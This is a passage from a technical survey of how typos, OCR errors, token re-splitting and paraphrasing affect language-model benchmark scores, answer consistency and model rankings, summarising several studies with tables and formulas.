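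| Paraphrase (worst of three kinds) | −0.4 | −5.7 | −0.6 | +1.8 |

Typos were the worst change for GPT-5, but they lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 4.3 points. Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop came from runs of up to ten extra spaces, which few people would type. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, typos lowered its score by only about 2 percent. The test also put typos in about half the words in a question, so an ordinary careless message should do less harm.

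The averages are rough because the six benchmarks gave very different results. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for the worst word-level loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

For seven of the eight models, even the worst kind of paraphrase lowered the score by at most 1.2 points, and both Llama 3.1 models did better on the new wording, perhaps because it was easier. GPT-5 lost more, and it also lost about 4 points when the prompt included a persona, so in this mode almost any change to the question seems to lower its score. This pattern probably isn't due to an unusually lucky run on the clean questions, because GPT-5 scored between 73.2 and 74.8 when the team merely padded the ends of the prompt, close to its clean score of 74.0. Typos lowered the score of each of the two commercial models by about 4 points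 more than the worst paraphrase did. This comparison is crude, since the team did not match the paraphrases to the typos in size.

Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points, the largest average loss in these runs.

Perturbations can also change which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after every perturbation, and the order changed in 63 percent of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because any swap between neighbours among the six models counts as a change, and two of the models were less than 2 points apart on average. After typos, the average rank correlation was 0.82, roughly what three swaps between neighbours would produce. When the prompt contained worked examples, even the mildest perturbations changed the order on about half the tasks. Since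 each variant was run only once, some of these swaps would probably have happened on a rerun of the clean questions.

Word-level damage lowered scores far more on the programming problems in HumanEval than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6 to 1.8 percent and Qwen3-32B from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. On GSM8K, the same group of changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by about 3 points and Qwen3-32B's by about 15. In HumanEval, the models copied the damage into their code, for example by writing the variable "number" as "numbe r", and the programs no longer ran. The logic was often right, so the drop is poor evidence that the models misunderstood the task.

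### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering seems to help only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces, with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy fell 2.8 points without chain of thought, from 92.0 to 89.2 percent, and 2.4 points with it, from 93.0 to 90.6 percent. GPT-5, used as a judge, also scored the reasoning slightly lower on damaged questions, and extra steps can't help much if the damage has already made the first step wrong.

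These losses are about half as large as those in the table, although the model and the three kinds of damage are the same. One reason may be that this analysis left out questions for which the scoring program found no readable answer. If damaged questions lead to more unreadable answers, part of the loss in the main results comes from answer format. Larger benchmarks may also have counted for more here, and Opus 4.5 lost little on MMLU, which is large. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

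The evidence on reasoning is limited. GPT-5's results come from its minimal mode, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on how well it can handle damaged questions. Zhao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on 60 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the largest model held up best.

### Typos by task and language

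Zhao and colleagues used their typo generator, MulTypo, to test 18 open models in twelve languages. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, and the other half were instruction-tuned versions of them, further trained to follow instructions. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMMLU), school mathematics (MGSM) and translation (Flores200).

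Even one typo per ten words lowered the scores. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, the smallest lost 9.9 percent of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7 percent. The loss also shrank with size in the OLMo models, from 9.5 to 4.3 percent. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7 percent and the middle one lost 8.2 percent, so size does not reliably predict robustness.

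Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the loss from typos. Adding worked examples to the prompt had the same effect on the Gemma and Qwen models. Romanou and colleagues found similar results except with Qwen3-32B, which lost 7.5 points to typos without worked examples and 18.3 points with them. The other five open-weight models lost about as much with worked examples as without them, or somewhat less.

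Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning tasks most. The Qwen models' average on MGSM fell from about 40 percent on clean text to about 27 percent at seven typos per ten words, while their XNLI scores hardly changed at one typo per ten words. But XNLI has only three possible answers, so a model that guesses still gets about a third of them right. When typos rose from one to seven per ten words, Gemma 3 4B's scores in four languages fell from 55.8 to 43.2 on XNLI and from 53.8 to 38.8 on MGSM. Relative to guessing, this model was more fragile on XNLI, where it lost more than half of its lead, than on MGSM, where guessing is nearly useless and it lost 28 percent.

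The kind of typo can matter more than the rate. At seven typos per ten words, Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8 percent of the MGSM problems with typos from MulTypo, 16.4 percent with mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history, and 12.0 percent with random typos that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo's typos did the least harm in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. That doesn't explain why the real mistakes from Wikipedia did so much harm, although not all of those edits were typos. MulTypo also protects numbers from typos, which may have helped in mathematics.

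The effect of typos also varied widely by language. With one typo per ten words, the Gemma models' average over all tasks fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian, and the Qwen models' average fell from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. In English, the Gemma average rose from 56.4 to 57.5. Typos are unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so the rise suggests roughly how much these averages vary by chance. The Gemma models also translated damaged English into other languages more reliably than damaged text in other languages into English. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training data and to familiarity with the Latin alphabet. But some benchmarks don't cover every language, so the averages for two languages may come from different mixtures of tasks.

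### Typos combined with learners' English

Liu and colleagues tested stronger models with the same typo generator. They limited answers on the closed-ended benchmarks to 100 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. On GSM8K, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Typos per word | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
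| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |

At one typo per ten words, a rate people might reach, each model lost between 1 and 3 points. The gap between strong and weak models appeared only under heavy damage. GPT-5.2 scored 91.0 percent at the highest rate, which is remarkable because human raters found that more than a third of the prompts they checked at that rate had lost something essential. Those prompts came from six benchmarks, and the GSM8K problems may have lost less than the rest because MulTypo does not change numbers. GPT-5.2 can probably also reconstruct some text that people consider lost.

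The same model did much worse on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. GPT-5.2 met all the requirements on 78.4 percent of the clean prompts and 52.9 percent of those with 0.7 typos per word. A typo in a required keyword can make a model fail the check even if it does exactly what the damaged prompt asks. On AlpacaFarm, where a second language model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply, GPT-5.2's score fell only slightly, from 92.2 to 91.4. If GPT-5.2's replies are usually much better than the reference, they can get noticeably worse and still win, so the test may be too easy to show a loss.

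Real messages often contain several problems at once, so Liu and colleagues also put typos into text that imitates the grammar and word choice of people learning English. They compared the combined loss with the sum of the two separate losses:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{learner}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

On GSM8K, imitating an Arabic speaker's English lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.1 points, and the heaviest typos lowered it by 5.8. Together they lowered it by 32.2 points, slightly more than the 30.9 their separate effects add up to, so δ is −1.3. Over all models and settings on GSM8K, δ averaged almost exactly zero. On MMLU, however, the combined loss for Llama 3 8B was about 11 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses, perhaps because the second kind of damage can do little more harm to a question that the first has already ruined.

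The effects of other pairs of changes do not simply add up. Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 45 percent, far more than either change did alone. The order of the changes also affected the result.

Many of the prompts rewritten in learners' English also failed the raters' check, so GPT-5.2 probably failed some of these problems because the rewriting had removed necessary content. The 25-point loss therefore does not show how the model would handle a message from a real Arabic speaker, which would normally contain the necessary facts.

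### Scanned text

For OCR errors, the most direct evidence comes from Piryani and colleagues. They gave six open models, the newest from late 2024, a passage from an old newspaper or book and a question about it. Each model worked once from the raw scan and once from the corrected text. One of the measures was the share of replies that contained the expected answer. By this measure, the results for Qwen2.5 72B were:

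| Language | Average CER | Average WER | Corrected text | Raw scan | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 60.0 percent | 54.3 percent | 9 percent |
| French | 0.05 | 0.19 | 57.6 percent | 46.1 percent | 20 percent |
| German | 0.28 | 0.87 | 16.4 percent | 6.5 percent | 60 percent |

The German row is almost useless as evidence about the models, because a language model wrote the questions and answers from "corrected" German text that still contained many errors. A native speaker rated the correctness of a sample of the answers at only 1.6 out of 5 on average.

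The French result is more puzzling because the French scans had half as many character errors as the English ones, but the relative loss was twice as large. French answers were longer, averaging 3.1 words against 2.1 in English, so errors had more chances to fall inside the answer. The measure is strict about such errors. Given a German passage with "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister", a model repeated the misspelled title, and Piryani and colleagues call its reply incorrect although it names the right man.

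They also used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of the expected answer. The models' scores fell by only 2 to 5 percent in English and 1 to 2 percent in French. BERTScore probably understates the loss, because it gives some credit to replies that are only on the right subject. The better measure depends on the use, since a historian will recognise a mayor's misspelled name, but a program that looks it up in a database may not find him.

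To see which errors do the most harm, Piryani and colleagues grouped the passages by whether they had few, some or many substitutions, did the same for insertions and deletions, and tested Gemma 2 27B on each group. In English and French, BERTScore fell most steeply as substitutions became more common. Insertions mattered little until there were a lot of them. But the average English passage had 75 substitutions, 39 insertions and 12 deletions, so the passages with many substitutions are mostly the worst scans. The French evidence is somewhat better, because substitutions did the most damage there even though deletions were more common. A firmer test would give a model several versions of the same passage, each with a different kind of error but the same number of errors.

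Having a model correct corrupted text before answering may not help. On a small English subset, 58.1 percent of Gemma 2 27B's replies contained the expected answer when it worked from the correct text, compared with 46.2 percent when it worked from the raw scan and 43.1 percent when it first corrected the scan itself. However, exact matches rose from 9.4 to 12.3 percent with that correction, so it seems to have repaired some answers and damaged others. Asking the model to correct its finished answer without the passage gave worse results on both measures than leaving the answer alone.

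### Losses in search and in reading

Piryani and colleagues always gave the model the right passage, so the accuracy losses they measured come from how the model read the passage or how its answer was scored. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model, so scanning errors can hurt both the search and the answer. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions, the model answers 80 percent of those questions correctly, and it never answers correctly without the passage. The system then gets 72 percent right. If scanning errors lower each rate by 10 points, to 80 and 70 percent, the system gets 56 percent right, a drop of 16 points.

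A tester can separate the two stages by searching the scanned collection but giving the model a clean copy of whatever the search finds. Any remaining loss comes from the search. Searching a clean collection and giving the model the scanned passages instead isolates the loss from reading.

Search appears to be quite sensitive to errors in the text. Piryani and colleagues cite one study in which document retrieval began to worsen at a WER of only 5 percent, and another in which OCR errors caused a search to miss 7 percent of the relevant documents. *Lost in OCR Translation* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests with OHRBench, the benchmark introduced in *OCR Hinders RAG*, even the best OCR systems often failed to produce text good enough for a searchable collection.

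One way around the problem is to skip OCR and search images of the pages. A study by Most and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, sorted into four levels of quality, from clean digital files to almost illegible scans. The OCR system did better on kinds of documents that the image model had not seen in training, although the researchers had expected image search to cope better with bad scans. The OCR system used a model with 90 billion parameters and the image system one with 7 billion, so the result may partly reflect the difference in size. It is still good evidence that a strong OCR model can keep text search competitive on poor scans.

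### What a typo does to the tokens

A typo changes a word's letters and can also break a familiar word into unusual tokens. For example, "opneed", a misspelling of "opened", might reach the model as "op" followed by "need", a common word with its own meaning.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on HumanEval prompts that kept every character but were divided into tokens differently. For example, the model might receive "prob" and "able" in place of the single token "probable". The paper compared the effect of this change with that of ordinary typos.

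The model failed least often on the unchanged prompts, more often on those with typos, and most often on the re-split ones. Unusual tokens can therefore do a lot of harm even when the spelling is perfect. But the re-split prompts also contained the most tokens, which suggests that re-splitting disturbed more of the text than the typos did, so the experiment does not show that unusual tokens do more harm than wrong letters. The method also differed, because the model chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities for the unchanged prompts but always took the most probable token for the other two. Re-splitting made less difference on GSM8K than on HumanEval, and in both benchmarks the model solved some problems more often after re-splitting.

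The model seems to learn to cope with odd tokens as a by-product of ordinary training. Jain and colleagues took copies of the model from different stages of training and compared each copy's internal state at the end of a prompt with its state at the end of the re-split version. As training went on, the difference shrank in every layer (step of computation) they examined except the last, where it grew. Typos showed the same pattern. The researchers also cite evidence that a model's early layers can put the fragments of a word back together.

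The results for split words in Brittlebench also test this explanation. Splitting a word with a space changes its tokens but keeps all its letters in order. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.3 points from split words, about two thirds of its loss from typos. Qwen3-8B lost only 0.5 points from split words, compared with 8.5 from typos. The default settings split fewer words than they misspelled, which makes the comparison uneven but can hardly explain such a large gap. Qwen3-8B apparently handles unusual tokens much better than wrong letters. The typos in that study often changed several letters in a word, which can leave too little of it to recognise.

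In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on damaged Wikipedia text. Keyboard typos in 5 percent of the characters raised the loss from 3.92 to 5.91. If the typos fall independently, about 23 percent of five-letter words contain at least one. Replacing 30 percent of the words with synonyms raised the loss to 5.43, and replacing 30 percent with random words raised it to 7.38. As a rough comparison per altered word, a typo seems to disturb this model's predictions more than a synonym does and less than a random word. Part of the increase from typos comes from the misspelled words themselves, which are hard to predict even for a model that understands the rest of the sentence.

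### Whether robustness follows from skill

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's robustness on a task depends mostly on how well it does the task. If they are right, models will become robust on each task as they master it, and researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Every question appeared in 24 versions, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in robustness.

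The agreement is more than a side effect of high scores. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model has to label as positive or negative, the models were right 95 to 97 percent of the time. If a model made its errors independently, with a 97 percent chance of being right on each version, it would be right on all 24 with probability

$$0.97^{24} \approx 0.48$$

For 81 to 94 percent of the reviews, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions. They made most of their mistakes on a few difficult reviews, and the wording hardly affected their answers to the rest.

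Some of the correlation is built in, however, because a question that a model gets right in every version raises both its accuracy and its robustness. The benchmarks also range from very easy to very hard, with an average accuracy of 97 percent on IMDB and 45 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions. A strong trend across such different tasks is weak evidence of how two models compare on the same task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both right about 94 percent of the time on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but the larger model was robust on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller one on 56 percent.

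A model can even be consistent because it gets almost everything wrong. In an older benchmark of questions about tables, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use as further evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4 percent on one set of financial questions. It had the highest robustness score of the fourteen models there, presumably because it failed on almost every version.

Their noise settings replaced spaces with other characters or added random strings to the ends of the prompt, but included no typos or scanning errors. The studies of typos are therefore an independent test of the argument, and they support it only in part. In the GSM8K results from Liu and colleagues, the two models with the best scores on clean text lost about 6 points under the heaviest typos, while the two weaker models lost about 19. Jain and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of its training.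 Failures on normal and re-split prompts fell together from stage to stage, and dropped markedly once its developers began training it to follow instructions.

The results of Romanou and colleagues fit the argument less well. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same clean accuracy, 78.6 and 78.5 percent, but typos lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by twice as much. Across all eight models, clean accuracy explains only about 11 percent of the variance in typo loss in a simple correlation. Eight models is a small sample, and a weak model has fewer points to lose, but a close link should still have been visible. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested are also a problem for the argument, since instruction tuning improved their clean scores but not their robustness. On IFEval, GPT-5.2 had the best clean score of four models and the largest loss from typos, though damaged keywords may explain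 the loss.

These studies measure how many points models lose, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure whether answers stay the same, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model that has mastered a task will usually withstand light noise, but that its score on clean text doesn't reliably predict how it will handle heavy typos. The strongest models in these studies date from late 2025. If skill does make models more robust, newer models should lose fewer points on the same benchmarks, which testers can check by giving them the same corrupted questions.

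## What reworded copies show about consistency

A good paraphrase changes the wording of a passage but keeps its content and, unlike a typo, doesn't damage the text. Consistency is how much a model's answers agree when the same content is worded differently. It is separate from accuracy, since a model can repeat a wrong answer or keep its average score while many of its answers change.

### Counting agreement

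Suppose a tester makes five paraphrases of the Harlow passage and asks when the bridge opened. The model answers 1907 four times and 1931 once. Five answers make ten pairs. The four matching answers form six pairs that agree, and the odd one out disagrees with each of the other four. Pairwise agreement is therefore 6/10, or 60 percent. With k answers in total, of which n_a are the answer a,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a - 1)}{k(k-1)}$$

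The tester calculates this for every passage and averages the results.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced this measure for language models. Their test set, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact. Every model they tried had poor consistency, though the results varied widely between kinds of fact. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel measures consistency only for facts with a single correct answer. A person has one place of birth but may have worked in several cities, so two different answers about where they worked could both be right.

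Other measures give different figures for the same five Harlow answers. The most common answer has a share of 80 percent. Faghih and colleagues calculate the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, but they allow the same answer to be drawn twice, which gives 32 percent disagreement instead of 40. The strictest measure is whether all the answers match, and here they don't. That result depends on the number of paraphrases, because each added paraphrase may produce a different answer but can't make answers that already differ match.

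The tester also has to decide what counts as a different answer. Faghih and colleagues tested models on reworded problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B's results for two random wordings of a problem differed 11 percent of the time when they recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, and 45 percent of the time when they compared the answers themselves. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3 and 5 percent. Llama 3 8B often got a problem wrong under every wording, but with a different wrong answer each time.

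### Steady scores and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, with instructions to vary the structure or the tone, and rejected any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions were much less consistent. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9 percent of the questions right both in the original wording and by majority vote over the wordings. But the majority result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original result on 23.1 percent of the questions.

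The spread is also wide for stronger models. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that most models find hard.

| Model and questions | Right on original | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 percent | 25.0 percent | 49.2 percent |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 percent | 58.5 percent | 85.7 percent |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 percent | 7.6 percent | 31.0 percent |
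| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 percent | 40.2 percent | 72.2 percent |

Faghih and colleagues treat the last column as an estimate of the information a model has stored but can't always retrieve, because a model is unlikely to produce a correct answer by chance. That is reasonable when the answer is an obscure name on SimpleQA, but less convincing for TruthfulQA, where a question may have only a few plausible answers and every extra wording gives the model another chance to produce a correct one by luck.

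Many of the changes on SimpleQA are in whether the model answers at all. GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8 percent of the original questions and 63.6 percent of the paraphrases, so it gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers to the paraphrases. Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1 percent of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of its changes (21.8 percent of questions) must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. These switches are real inconsistencies, but they are weak evidence of what the model knows.

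The same problem affects a remedy that Faghih and colleagues tried, in which the model paraphrases a question itself before answering. This helped six of seven models get more SimpleQA questions right. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 percent while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so the remedy mainly made it guess more. GPT-4.1 did better, as its right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers barely increased.

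Reasoning before answering made all six Qwen3 models more consistent on TruthfulQA, and the share of changed results for the 8B model fell from 15.7 to 8.0 percent. On SimpleQA, however, the three largest models became less consistent. Reasoning may help a model understand a question, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with multiple-choice questions. They gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. The answer options and their order stayed the same. Depending on the benchmark, models on average chose the same option in all six versions for 70 to 85 percent of the questions.

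To see what this does to scores, they built 1,000 new versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the middle half of these versions, and only one scored lower. Because MMLU has thousands of questions, each model's score is nearly the same across the random versions, so even a small loss puts a model among the 28. The count is good evidence that rewording lowers scores, but it doesn't show by how much. Neither study reports a noise floor, so some of the changed answers might have changed even if the same wording had been rerun.

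### New words and new sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on two separate sets of reworded text, one with new vocabulary and one with new sentence structure. Llama 3.3 70B made the first set by replacing words with synonyms. For the second, a grammar program found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as from active to passive, and the same Llama model made the change.

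They used MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD (in which the model has to find the answer in a passage), and AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about medical cases. The average losses were:

| | MMLU, accuracy | SQuAD, word overlap with the answer (F1) | AMEGA, score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 points |
| New structure | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 points |

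*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found a similar pattern in older models. The probabilities that models gave to active and passive versions of a sentence correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, but those for pairs of sentences with synonymous or closely related words correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language. But some of their synonyms damaged the questions, even though they had told the Llama model to keep technical terms. In their example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". On SQuAD, they protected the answer phrase from the synonyms, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than new structure. This suggests that damaged terms account for a good part of the gap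 between the two on MMLU. The comparison is also uneven because the structural changes affected only the main clause of a sentence, and only where the grammar allowed it.

Damaged terms may also help explain the odd result that larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss). A model that can use the name of Maslow's theory to answer a question may lose points when the name disappears. Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 25.7 percent on the original four-option questions, was practically guessing and lost only 0.9 points.

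### Whether rankings survive rewording

Lunardi and colleagues report that the order of the models largely held, while Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle. Both measure the change in order with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means the order is unchanged. The 23 models in the study by Kostić and colleagues make 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means about 3 pairs swapped places and 0.87 means about 16 did.

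The two studies agree about MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues found a tau above 0.9 on all six of their benchmarks, including MMLU, where Kostić and colleagues found 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for new structure. The disagreement comes from SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87), which Lunardi and colleagues did not use. Kostić and colleagues attribute the instability to the complexity of these two tasks, but both tests are also much smaller than their version of MMLU, which has 15,858 questions, so chance affects the MMLU scores far less.

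Rankings also change more easily when models have similar scores. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th place when the text was reworded with synonyms, and gpt-oss-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the text was restructured. These ranks seem to come from a score for how close each answer is in meaning to the correct one. Less than one point separated 8th place from 14th on that score, so a tiny change could move a model several places. Lunardi and colleagues tested models with average accuracies from 24 to 87 percent, so the order of most pairs was hard to reverse.

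They also compared the original ranking with each model's median score over the 1,000 random versions, which reduces the effect of any one paraphrase. Kostić and colleagues used a single variant of each kind. Calculating tau separately for each of the 1,000 versions would show how much one rewording can reorder the models.

The studies apply different standards for judging whether rankings are stable. For synonyms on SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues found a tau of 0.93 but did not count the rankings as strictly equivalent, because the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.83. Lunardi and colleagues would have called the same 0.93 stable. Neither verdict helps much in choosing between two models with similar scores. Comparing those two models directly, question by question, on several wordings is better.

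### Summaries and other free text

A program can easily check whether two dates match, but two good summaries of a long passage may share few words. Counting shared words therefore penalises harmless rewording, and comparing embeddings can miss a wrong date. An LLM judge can compare meanings instead, but its scores may also be inconsistent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this problem using five similar sets of scoring instructions for the same answer. At a minimum, the tester should give the judge the same instructions for every comparison.

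Counting the pairs of outputs that agree works better here than sorting outputs into groups. Suppose three outputs give the opening date as "May 1907", "1907" and "June 1907". A lenient judge may count "1907" as matching both of the others, but "May 1907" and "June 1907" contradict each other. No grouping describes this correctly, but counting pairs gives two agreements out of three.

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of original and altered articles. One of the models was the small BART-base, which the researchers trained to summarise news. They trained it using SMART, an existing method for making models robust.

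| Change to the article | Edits per word of summary | Difference in meaning (1 − BERTScore) | Change in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and deleted words | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.1 percent |
| Synonyms | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.1 percent |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1.8 percent |

When the article was paraphrased, the wording of the summary changed almost entirely, but the summary matched the reference about as well as before. Much of the new wording is expected because summaries of these news articles tend to reuse phrases from the text. The summary's meaning also changed, which is more worrying, though this may partly reflect a different choice of facts. The difference in meaning depends on the training method, and with another method, R3F, it was 0.64 for typos and 0.75 for paraphrases.

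Li and colleagues argue that a summary can stay similar overall while one crucial name, number or conclusion changes, and that a single score for the whole text hides this. Their method splits the output into segments at punctuation marks and represents each segment by an embedding e from inside the model. It then matches the segments of the two versions by meaning and calculates a drift for each segment u:

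$$d_u = \sum_v T_{uv}\,\big(1 - \cos(e_u, e'_v)\big)$$

Here T is the weight of the match between segment u in one version and segment v in the other, and the bracketed term is close to 0 when the two have similar meanings. Training then penalises the segments whose meanings differ most between versions.

The study does not test whether changes concentrate in a few important segments, though the idea is plausible. Li and colleagues use drift to train models and don't report which segments changed or how often. During training, they calculate drift while the model processes the same reference summary twice, once with each version of the article, so it doesn't compare two summaries the model wrote freely. They suggest giving more weight to names and numbers but leave that for later work.

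To find where two summaries differ, a tester can split each into single claims and mark each claim as kept, missing or contradicted in the other. A summary that leaves out the opening of the Harlow bridge may only reflect a different choice of what to include, but one that dates the opening to 1901 when the source text gives another year contains an error.

### Agreement as a sign of a correct answer

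If a question has only one right answer and a model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the model may repeat the same mistake. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones on 16 models and six benchmarks. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one.

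Researchers compared how much a model's answers agree across paraphrases of a question with how much they agree when the model answers the same question repeatedly with random sampling on. They also tried their own method, which puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers shift.

| Benchmark | Paraphrases | Same question repeated | Neutral sentence added |
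|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, high school statistics | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Checking whether answers agree across paraphrases helped flag doubtful answers on four of the six benchmarks, but it was little better than guessing on the statistics questions. On every benchmark, it did slightly worse than repeating the original question. Wu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning, which would make right answers look unstable. For someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers, repeating the question is simpler and works at least as well.

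Agreement across paraphrases is also a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. On SimpleQA, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 41 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also found questions that many models got wrong in the same way whatever the context, including a cluster in the statistics test. They suspect that common misconceptions are the cause.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found that small models became both more accurate and more consistent as they received more training data. In the tests by Lunardi and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 for smaller ones. Six small models with almost identical scores of about 24 percent probably account for much of the negative correlation. A model that always picks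 the same option number gets such a score and is perfectly consistent without using the question.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

Sometimes the answer should change because the rewording has removed an ambiguity. A model asked "When did the Harlow bridge close?" may reply that the passage mentions only a closure to carts. If the question is reworded as "From what year could carts no longer cross?", the model should answer 1931. Both replies are right, but a program that compares them will record a disagreement. Emphasis matters most in summaries. If a paraphrase begins with the ban on carts instead of the bridge's opening, a one-sentence summary may reasonably mention the ban and leave out the opening.

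Paraphrasing can also change the task by accident. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write their paraphrases and told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". One of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks which of four endings best continues an unfinished text, so a paraphrase that supplies its own ending may spoil the question. They found the same average accuracy on the first and last of the five paraphrases, and they take this as support for the paraphrases' quality. But both sets could have drifted from the original, so the result shows only that they were about equally hard.

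Faulty paraphrases may explain much of the accuracy drop that Faghih and colleagues found on GSM8K. Human judgments agreed with their automatic check on 92.4 percent of the paraphrases, which suggests that several percent changed the meaning of the question. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, strong and weak alike, as it would if about one paraphrase in twenty were faulty. Most models lost less than 2 points when scored on their majority answer across a question's paraphrases, which a few faulty ones rarely change.

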